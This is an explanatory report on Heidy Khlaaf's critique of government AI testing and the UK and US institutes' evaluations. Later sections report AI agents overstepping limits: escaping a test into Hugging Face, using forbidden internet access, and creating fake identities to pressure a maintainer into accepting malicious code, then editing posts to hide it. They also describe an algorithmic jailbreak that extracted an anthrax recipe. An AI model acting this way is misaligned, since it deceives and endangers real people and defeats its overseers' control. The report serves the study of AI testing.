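# Heidy Khlaaf on AI Safety Institutes, AI summits and government testing of AI models

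## The institutes, the summits and what Khlaaf has said about them

An AI Safety Institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain and the United States each founded one in late 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, and several other governments followed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, doubts that these institutes' tests can show a model to be safe. She is the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group that persistently criticizes the large AI companies. According to its biography of her, she has audited the safety of software for drones and large nuclear power plants, and led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI.

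Khlaaf has said little about the institutes themselves. Her only known remarks are one statement from February 2025, and a sentence and some citations in a paper from that April. She has argued in much more detail against this kind of testing in general. Those arguments clearly apply to the institutes' work, but she has rarely made that connection explicitly.

### A taskforce, two summits and two institutes

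The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the government set up inside its science department in 2023. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In its first progress report, that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) justified the state's involvement by saying that without a neutral third party to run the evaluations, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". It also reported that in June the department had employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job.

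The Taskforce therefore relied on outside partners. One was the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, which was to study the risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet, and the Taskforce named Khlaaf as the leader of that work. She was the firm's engineering director for machine-learning assurance, according to TIME's short profile, *Heidy Khlaaf*. Her first role in this history was therefore as a government partner. She doesn't seem to have said publicly how the collaboration went.

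The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government told MPs that the capabilities of powerful systems "will only increase". That worry about what models would soon be able to do shaped the body the summit produced. Ministers turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and presented the plan to Parliament that month in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the United States, a 2023 executive order created the sister institute, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.

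Much of the two bodies' work with models is capability evaluation. Testers set a model tasks to see whether it can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. An engineer certifying a reactor or an aircraft instead starts with a particular system in a particular use and asks how it could fail and hurt someone. Khlaaf objects when people treat a capability score as an answer to that question.

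The Bletchley summit produced commitments to pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. AI Now took part in the summit. Its executive director, Amba Kak, praised the commitments but warned that governments risked entrenching a few private companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. Khlaaf has made no known comment on the summit, so Kak's view can't be assumed to be hers.

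South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of institutes, and sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, with thresholds beyond which they would judge a model's risks intolerable. The companies would set those thresholds themselves, with governments at most advising. Shortly before the summit, the British institute published headline results from its first technical exercise, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous behaviour, and the strength of models' safeguards. The institute's *Our fourth progress report* describes the models tested as publicly available, so these first published results did not come from pre-deployment tests.

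### Access by consent

Both institutes see unreleased models because developers give them access. Neither is a regulator, and neither can block a release or order a company to hand over a model.

The US institute, now called CAISI, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed during the Biden administration, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more companies in May 2026. These three agreed to submit their models "voluntarily", according to MyJoyOnline's *US to safety test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Voluntary testing can still be thorough. The Standard's *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US gov't* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced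 safety guardrails so that testers could probe for national security risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has had similar help, crediting Anthropic and OpenAI with "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that the companies keep from the public.

Companies that share their models voluntarily can also withhold them, and their home government can ask them to. In October 2026 the Trump administration dropped a request that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from the British institute until release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) is the source for this, and it relies on a single report in the Telegraph. If that report is right, Britain's access before release to the models it most wants to test depended for a while on a US government decision.

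The US government has held models back, but its testing centre, CAISI, did not make those decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre's test results are advisory, and companies or officials elsewhere in government decide whether to act on them.

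### Both institutes drop the word "safety"

The third summit met in Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025. France and India co-chaired it, according to techUK's *AI Safety*. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement, as Opinio Juris noted in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

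Three days after the summit closed, the British science secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better suited a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

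In June 2025, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its brief also changed in substance. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* quotes two of the centre's aims, which are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The network agreed at Seoul has also dropped "safety" from its name. According to the AI Security Institute, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

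Opinio Juris concluded that the AI Security Institute and CAISI now deal only with security risks. That looks too strong for the British institute. In June 2026 it released a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, which has little to do with weapons. It still belongs to the science department, and its *About* page puts testing leading systems before their public release at the top of its work. CAISI also still tests models, under director Chris Fall, whose predecessor reportedly lasted four days. Axios had expected the centre to shift from safety to acceleration in 2025 but found that it had kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

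### What Khlaaf has said, in order

Khlaaf's earliest article that people might connect with the summits is *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023), published in TIME on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit. In it she criticised AI companies for comparing their technology to nuclear weapons while resisting anything like nuclear regulation for the products they already sell. She criticised OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and the lobbying around the EU's AI Act, but mentioned neither the summit nor any institute.

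In one passage of the article, Khlaaf objected to a proposal by OpenAI's founders for a regulatory agency that would concentrate on existential risk. She said it separated hypothetical catastrophes from the harms that existing systems already cause. She argued that small failures compound into large ones, so a government that can't control today's harms has no basis for controlling bigger ones later. A reader in November 2023 could easily have applied this argument to a summit about frontier risks. But Khlaaf was then leading work for the Taskforce that fed into the summit, and nothing in the article suggests that she saw the British effort as an example of this problem.

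After that comes a gap. No statement by Khlaaf on the Seoul summit has surfaced, either from the time or in retrospect.

Her most direct remarks followed the renaming of the British institute in February 2025. Along with the new name, the government had announced a partnership between the institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the science arm of the Ministry of Defence. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf focused on the partnership, which she took as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models for defence. She argued that such models are open to cyberattack and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the institute's signals that it might investigate these risks, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could give the systems a "clean chit before they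 are ready".

She also set the condition that the systems get independent, safety-critical evaluation, which "must be insulated from industry partnerships". That is close to the Taskforce's own remark about homework, so in principle the two sides agree that companies shouldn't grade themselves, but what counts as independent is a problem. An institute that sees unreleased models with the developers' permission, and has since announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, is not insulated in any ordinary sense. Its defenders can reply that without the companies' cooperation it would have no unreleased models to test. That holds only while the law gives the institute no right of access, and Khlaaf did not discuss whether it should have one.

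*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a paper on military AI, came two months later. Khlaaf wrote it with Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have emptied safety engineering terms of their meaning, and that armed forces are lowering their standards as a result. The paper mentions the British institute in one sentence, after an account of Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West write that Lima adopted a "capabilities evaluation" approach in place of established defence practice, then ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. They add that other governments have taken similar approaches, and give the UK's "AI Security Institute", in quotation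 marks, as the example.

This is weak evidence about the institute. Lima asked how soldiers might use a model, whereas the institute mostly asks what a model might let criminals or hostile states do. The defence partnership narrows this difference, but Khlaaf and Myers West don't discuss it or examine any particular test the institute has run.

The footnotes are harsher than the text. For the comparison with Lima, Khlaaf and Myers West cite the press release on the renaming and a 2024 post on safety cases by Geoffrey Irving of the institute. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) They had already cited the post, alongside the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as an example of work that replaces traditional safety claims with claims about capabilities and fails to justify its safety targets. The citation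 seems to imply that they think a public body has adopted the companies' way of reasoning about risk. That would be a more serious charge than superficial testing, and it's a pity they left it in a footnote.

Khlaaf and Myers West never name the US institute in the body of the paper, but they twice cite its November 2024 announcement of a government taskforce to test models for national security risks. One of those citations supports their complaint that general evaluations and "red-teaming", which in AI means probing a model for harmful outputs, have displaced the military's own methods of testing. They don't name Bletchley or Seoul either, but they fault global governance efforts, such as those of the United Nations, for never agreeing on how much risk from AI a society should tolerate, and they object to AI companies setting their own limits instead. The Seoul commitments fit that description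 well, but applying the criticism to them is an inference.

Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vance's line at the Paris summit about hand-wringing over safety, which went on to say that building would win the future, starting with "reliable power plants". They reply that safety engineering exists to make things like power plants reliable. The discipline developed around systems that must keep working and must not kill people, and the same methods serve both aims. They argue that years of talk about alignment (making a model's goals match human intentions) and speculative capabilities had moved the word "safety" so far from that meaning that a politician could dismiss it.

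They are right about the power plants, but the causal claim is weaker. Vance was attacking regulation in general, and a politician who thinks rules slow down industry would probably have been just as dismissive of safety in the engineering sense. The passage does explain why Khlaaf might not regret the removal of "safety" from the institutes' names, since on her view the word had already lost that sense. It doesn't follow that she prefers "security". In the same paper, Khlaaf and Myers West warn that rhetoric putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make national-security failures worse, because the two kinds of problem contribute to each other. They don't connect that warning to the British renaming, although they cite the government's announcement of it soon afterwards in the paper.

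Her emphasis seems to have changed little since. In November 2026 WIRED included her among ten experts on the dangers of AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to existing standards and methods for assessing risk.

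## Why Khlaaf thinks testing a model's capabilities does not show that it is safe

Khlaaf bases her argument on the engineering definition of safety, under which a system is safe if it doesn't harm people or its surroundings beyond a level that society has agreed to tolerate. Checking this requires knowing what the system is for, where it will run and how much risk is acceptable there. Capability evaluations usually don't specify any of these, so Khlaaf concludes that even an excellent result can't support a claim of safety. She makes the argument most fully in her 2025 paper with Myers West on military AI, but much of it comes from a report she wrote at Trail of Bits two years earlier.

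### Doing the task and doing no harm

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean something close to alignment. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that they were confusing what a system should do with what it must not do to others while doing it. In her example, an ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is to get into the right lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane line if this would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could pass every test of the ordinary requirement and still cause crashes.

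The institutes complicate this argument by testing for abilities that are themselves dangerous. If a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, it can't do harm in that way. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that worries about misuse are as old as nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and that a broad capability is not a hazard in the engineering sense, since it isn't tied to a context. The second point has some force, because engineers assess a risk by combining how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Showing that a model can explain a step in growing a virus doesn't establish either, because both depend on who has access to the model and what else they would need.

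### Safety for a stated use

For Khlaaf, this means that nobody can test a model for safety "in general". A general-purpose model has so many possible uses, each with its own ways of going wrong, that she called evaluating its safety "intractable" without defined operating conditions. Engineers of self-driving cars handle a version of this problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. An assessor can then examine what might go wrong within those conditions and what happens if the car leaves them. Khlaaf wanted AI developers to define the operating conditions for their systems in the same way.

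In the 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West say that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. The output may feed other systems that recommend targets, and errors can build up at each stage. A mistranslation that would annoy a tourist could get someone killed here. An overall translation score can't show how much harm an error would do, because that depends on how people use the output.

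An assessor also needs a threshold before testing starts, because otherwise a developer can call any result acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic bodies rather than developers to set the threshold. They complain that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind speak in their safety frameworks of avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or putting a number on the acceptable risk. It's hard to see what test result would show that such a promise had failed. In September 2026, Khlaaf made a similar complaint about predictions of human extinction, telling CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

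In a footnote, Khlaaf and Myers West are slightly less critical of an attempt to fix the problem, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues. They accept that it tries to make arguments about general safety easier to verify, but object that it still has no concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide how much risk is tolerable. Habli's group is academic and separate from the UK institute, so the footnote is no evidence of what Khlaaf thinks of the institute's own safety cases.

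Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for AI systems in defence, arguing that these systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. I doubt that this argument is enough to reject the threshold, either in defence or elsewhere. A hospital that uses software to read scans surely wants to know whether it misses more tumours than a radiologist does. But an average can hide mistakes that no radiologist would make, and an engineer would especially want to find those.

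### Verification, validation and the generic aircraft

Engineers check defence and safety-critical systems through verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its safety specification, while validation shows that it does its job without unacceptable risk where people will use it.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. To verify the model, testers might check that it flags every pair on an agreed list. To validate it, they would have to study a working ward, where records have gaps and doctors are in a hurry, and find out whether patients there are exposed to fewer dangerous prescriptions. Testers can learn a great deal about a general-purpose model, but they usually have no specification to verify it against and no particular setting in which to validate it.

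AI red-teaming has the same problem. Khlaaf and Myers West suspect that AI developers really want boundary testing, a verification technique that feeds a system extreme or unusual inputs to expose unknown failures. But a tester has to know where the boundary is and what harm would follow from crossing it. They add that developers use the results to patch a model's safeguards, and that researchers have repeatedly shown the patched safeguards to be brittle.

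Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with type certification in aviation, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design of aircraft against particular airworthiness requirements. No regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for every kind of use, because the requirements and the acceptable risk differ from one setting to another. They think it would be just as odd to test a model on puzzles and assorted tasks, then treat the score as evidence that it can safely help command troops or select targets.

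The analogy is good, though it doesn't rule out testing models on their own. The same aviation authority certifies engines, and an engine maker needn't know every aircraft that will use the engine. But an approved engine has stated limits, and the aircraft built around it still needs its own certificate. Testing a model could similarly help show that a larger system is safe, provided the testers had requirements to test the model against. Khlaaf and Myers West partly allow for this. They say that systematic safety thinking can make capability evaluations more useful, and cite a hazard analysis of code-writing models that Khlaaf and four co-authors published in 2022.

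### How many trials a failure rate takes

Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of thresholds precise enough to test against. A SIL sets a target for the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, won't work when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
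|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is the inverse of the one before it. A shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands makes the accident it guards against 1,000 times rarer.

The following calculation is this report's illustration, not Khlaaf's. It treats a model's refusal of dangerous requests as the safety function, and each dangerous request as a demand. If refusals fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, because a model with a 1% failure rate would get through that many with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05. Claiming a rate below 0.01% takes about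 30,000 trials without a failure.

These numbers of trials are enough only for the lenient ends of SIL 2 and SIL 4. The strict end of SIL 4 would take about 300,000 trials. A single failure would raise the number needed for the lenient end of SIL 2 from 299 to roughly 470.

Running 30,000 trials may not be difficult, since a computer can send the prompts automatically. But the trials must also be independent and representative of the requests the model will receive in use, which is harder to achieve. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question are not independent trials, and testers looking for dangerous behaviour don't sample requests at random.

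*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times account carried in The Indian Express, describes a test by the UK institute's red team. Testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. We could learn something about the algorithm from the share of prompts that got past the safeguard, but not how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use. The institute also removes many of the restrictions in public versions of models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, so those tests examine a different system from the one the public will get.

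The resulting error could make a model look either more or less safe than it is in ordinary use. Skilled testers will find failures that ordinary users never would, but a small team will also miss some that millions of users will find. If testers get an anthrax recipe by any method, that proves the safeguard can fail. It's much harder to draw a conclusion from a test in which nothing goes wrong.

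A serious objection is that a terrorist would search for a prompt that works, much as the red team does, so a determined attack may be the more realistic test for deliberate misuse. Khlaaf's framework seems better suited to accidents than to attacks. But testers still have to specify which attackers matter. The institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express, and whether that is reassuring depends on how skilled and patient real attackers are.

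Khlaaf might also object to the calculation itself. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, because a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions recur. Khlaaf therefore called it technically infeasible to measure software's safety through random failures. The calculation can still work, because its randomness comes from which requests arrive rather than from the software. But the tester then has to know the mix of requests, which again means knowing how the model will be used. It's less clear how her objection fits with a table of failure probabilities from two years later. Khlaaf and Myers West don't explain how anyone could show that a language model meets a SIL.

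### Her comments on particular tests

Khlaaf has said much less about particular tests, and not everything she has said about them rests on this argument. Her clearest comment on a test involving a government concerns Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that identifies conversations about building them. The company announced the classifier in August 2025 and reported 96% accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

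Khlaaf saw the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and "security theater", according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. She reasoned that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

In the 2025 paper she denies that such tests can establish safety, while here she doubts that there was much danger to begin with. Her doubt depends on Claude not having learned secrets in training, which outsiders can't easily check, and the NNSA is unlikely to publish anything sensitive that its experts got out of the model. Even without secrets, Claude might help a weapons maker by piecing together public information, in which case the classifier would still have a purpose.

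Her general argument would have been stronger. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the developers validated the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts, and that the agency confirmed whether it had judged them correctly. Three hundred trials would be just enough to support the 1% claim in the calculation above, but only if the classifier made no errors and the prompts resembled real use. Anthropic used synthetic prompts to protect its users' privacy, which is a decent reason, but the test couldn't show how the classifier would perform on real conversations.

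The accuracy figure is also hard to apply to real use, because accuracy depends on the mix of dangerous and harmless conversations. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9999% of the time. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* adds that early data from real conversations suggested the classifier worked well. By Khlaaf's standards that is better evidence, although someone still has to decide how many misses are tolerable.

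Khlaaf doesn't appear to have commented on any particular test by the UK institute. The closest she has come is criticizing Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model the company withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The Indian Express reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and that it published findings within six days of the announcement.

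In remarks that seem to be about Mythos, Khlaaf said that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools, and that withholding the model made it harder for experts to validate the company's claims, according to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. The newsletter Planet Earth and Beyond attributes a similar criticism to her and names the model in *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*.

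These demands are reasonable, because a tool that reports thousands of software flaws is much less impressive if most of them are false alarms. But the missing figures would only have made Anthropic's claim about the model's ability more credible, and by Khlaaf's own argument they couldn't have shown that Mythos was safe. The UK institute's access partly addresses her complaint about outside checks, though she doesn't seem to have said whether it satisfies her.

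Her general argument fits better with her response to a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well short of Hugging Face's data, according to AI Now Institute. On that view, the fault lay largely in the system around the models, and measuring the models' hacking ability would not have exposed it. Capability tests can still help engineers, who need to know how good the agents are at breaking out of a test environment when they build one.

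## The case for government testing and what the tests have found

The UK institute, abbreviated AISI under both its names, doesn't claim that its tests can show a model to be safe. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published three months after its launch, AISI wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that the goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and it took no responsibility for what developers chose to release.

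Khlaaf and AISI agree that a capability test can't certify a model. They could still disagree about how useful such a test is and whether governments and companies rely on it too much.

### What AISI says its tests are for

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the government founded the institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI described its evaluations as an early warning system and a secondary check. A warning system can be useful even if it misses things, so this standard is much easier to meet than certification. In one early exercise, AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This doesn't show whether any of the models was safe, but it would surely matter to an official worried about biological weapons.

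AISI also gave the state expertise it had lacked. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that previously only the AI companies could run such tests, and that they had a market incentive to press ahead whatever the results. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, told TIME that a body representing the public should make the pivotal decisions about AI, and that only governments could legitimately do so. A government that couldn't examine the models would have to rely on what the companies told it when making those decisions.

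The tests also find weaknesses that developers can fix. AISI and the firm Faculty AI got past one language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says that companies try to fix what his team reports and that "they actually strengthen their system with us", according to The Indian Express. He has an interest in saying so, but it's plausible, since companies would want to learn about weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

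AISI has remained modest about what its tests can show. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the science "too nascent" for independent tests to work as certification. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that evaluations couldn't confidently rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only happen inside the companies.

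The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, reached a similar view. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?* (2024). They found evaluations useful for understanding models but not enough on their own to determine whether a model, or a product built on it, is safe in real conditions. One reason, close to Khlaaf's, was that safety depends on the users, the interface and the tools a model can reach. They still wanted governments to invest in evaluations and thought that enough effort could overcome many of the problems. For now, they considered tests most useful for exploring risks and least ready to serve as a condition of sale.

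Two months earlier, Ada Lovelace Institute staff had written more harshly in *Safety first?* (2024) that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. AISI had already said that this was not its aim. The criticism seems fairer when applied to the government, which relied heavily on testing and had no binding rules for advanced models.

### Misuse and the need for a stated use

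The best argument for testing a model's dangerous abilities apart from any particular deployment is probably that criminals can use a model in ways its developer didn't intend. Khlaaf wants an assessor to begin with what a system is for, but an assessment of a model as a programming aid might never consider that someone could use it to break into a hospital's network.

Khlaaf replies that a capability without a context isn't a hazard. That is true, but the context could be an attack. An assessor can specify the attacker's skills, the target and the route to the harm, and then ask how much the model helps.

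AISI calls this risk modelling, and its staff concede in *Early lessons* that without it they "cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". If they're worried about an inexperienced attacker, for example, they want test prompts like those a novice would write, perhaps copied from recorded conversations with real novices. They also run human uplift studies, which compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search. The two sides are closer here than the misuse objection suggests, because AISI by its own account needs a stated misuse, even though it doesn't need a stated deployment.

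An early attempt came from Trail of Bits, where Khlaaf was to lead the work for the Taskforce. The firm's experts divided a cyberattack into stages and tasks, then scored language models on each task against expert performance. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The study examined a clearly defined misuse, but it relied on expert judgement and had no comparison with novices working without a model, so it couldn't measure how much difference a model would make. AISI credits the firm but doesn't name Khlaaf, so her part in the study is unclear.

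### A simulated attack by Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how much a capability result can contribute to an estimate of risk. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. They estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and set a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

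Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes show that the model can do this, but they are too few to determine how often it would. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network was also an easy target, with no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part,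 so the failure doesn't show whether it could have handled the industrial part.

The testers had told the model to attack, so they learned nothing about whether it would do so unasked. To estimate the risk in real use, they would also need to know how many networks are that weak, who can get the model, and what those people could already do without it.

Khlaaf would presumably press the last question. She complained in April that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with existing automated security tools. AISI's published comparison is with other AI models, but her complaint was about Anthropic, not AISI. She also called the Mythos announcement strategic, meant "to show that they're open for business", according to the AI Now Institute. She may well be right about the motive, but AISI's result is still good evidence that the model's abilities weren't just marketing, and it's more credible coming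 from AISI than it would have been from Anthropic.

### What agents did on the open internet

In July 2026 AISI ran a test that went wrong. According to the *Incident Report* it published in August, the team was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. They ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total. The models ran as agents, meaning that each worked through many steps on its own with software tools. The testers allowed internet access so that the agents could download those tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking.

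AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Anthropic confirmed that its own agent had created the fake identities, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*.

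| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs in this table weren't independent, so they don't establish a 21% failure rate for Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Testers had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. The misconfiguration doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

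The April test measured what a model could do when told to attack. These runs are better evidence of how agents behave, since nobody told them to deceive anyone. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI said in its technical report that the Mythos sequence was its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

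It is less clear whether the agent knew it was targeting a real person. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, thought it apparently did. AISI's own analysis is mixed, and its staff can't yet say how far the agent took the situation for a fictional test. Accounts of the instructions also differ somewhat. AISI says it hadn't specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet or avoid social engineering. According to Daily Sabah, however, OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. If OpenAI is right, its agent broke a rule and didn't merely exploit a gap in the instructions.

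We can say even less about risk in ordinary use, because these configurations weren't commercially available and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The attacks failed and AISI's investigators found no resulting real-world harm, but they admit that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

Khlaaf has no known comment on this incident. She said ordinary security engineering would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, so she would probably blame the controls around the agents. The cases differ because AISI's agents didn't break out of anything, but AISI's explanation partly supports blaming the controls. Its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. They also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and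 general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

Better controls would have protected the public from the test, but the behaviour would have been just as important to know about. A company thinking of giving such an agent access to its code and email would want to know that the agent may invent people to achieve its goal, and the company couldn't have learned that from a score for hacking ability.

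### Useful warning or false confidence

The July runs count in favour of partial testing, because AISI found a problem it hadn't anticipated. They also show that testing can itself create risks. Khlaaf worries instead that superficial scrutiny could give a system a "clean chit" before it is ready.

AISI's disclaimers are a fairly good answer to criticism of its own conduct. Ministers also don't seem to think testing is enough. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reported that Narayan, the UK's AI minister, thought the risks had grown and countries had to build their defences. But other people may be more reassured by a test than AISI intends. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's testing in documents released with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a customer could easily read that as an endorsement. Khlaaf's warning would be stronger with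 evidence that customers or officials do read it that way.

There is better evidence that a test could mislead by going out of date. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 that testing one version of a model may reveal little about a later one, and the AI Security Institute has since encountered this problem with Mythos Preview. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three successes for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise on The Last Ones could be luck, since two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence that the first result underestimated what the newer version could do.

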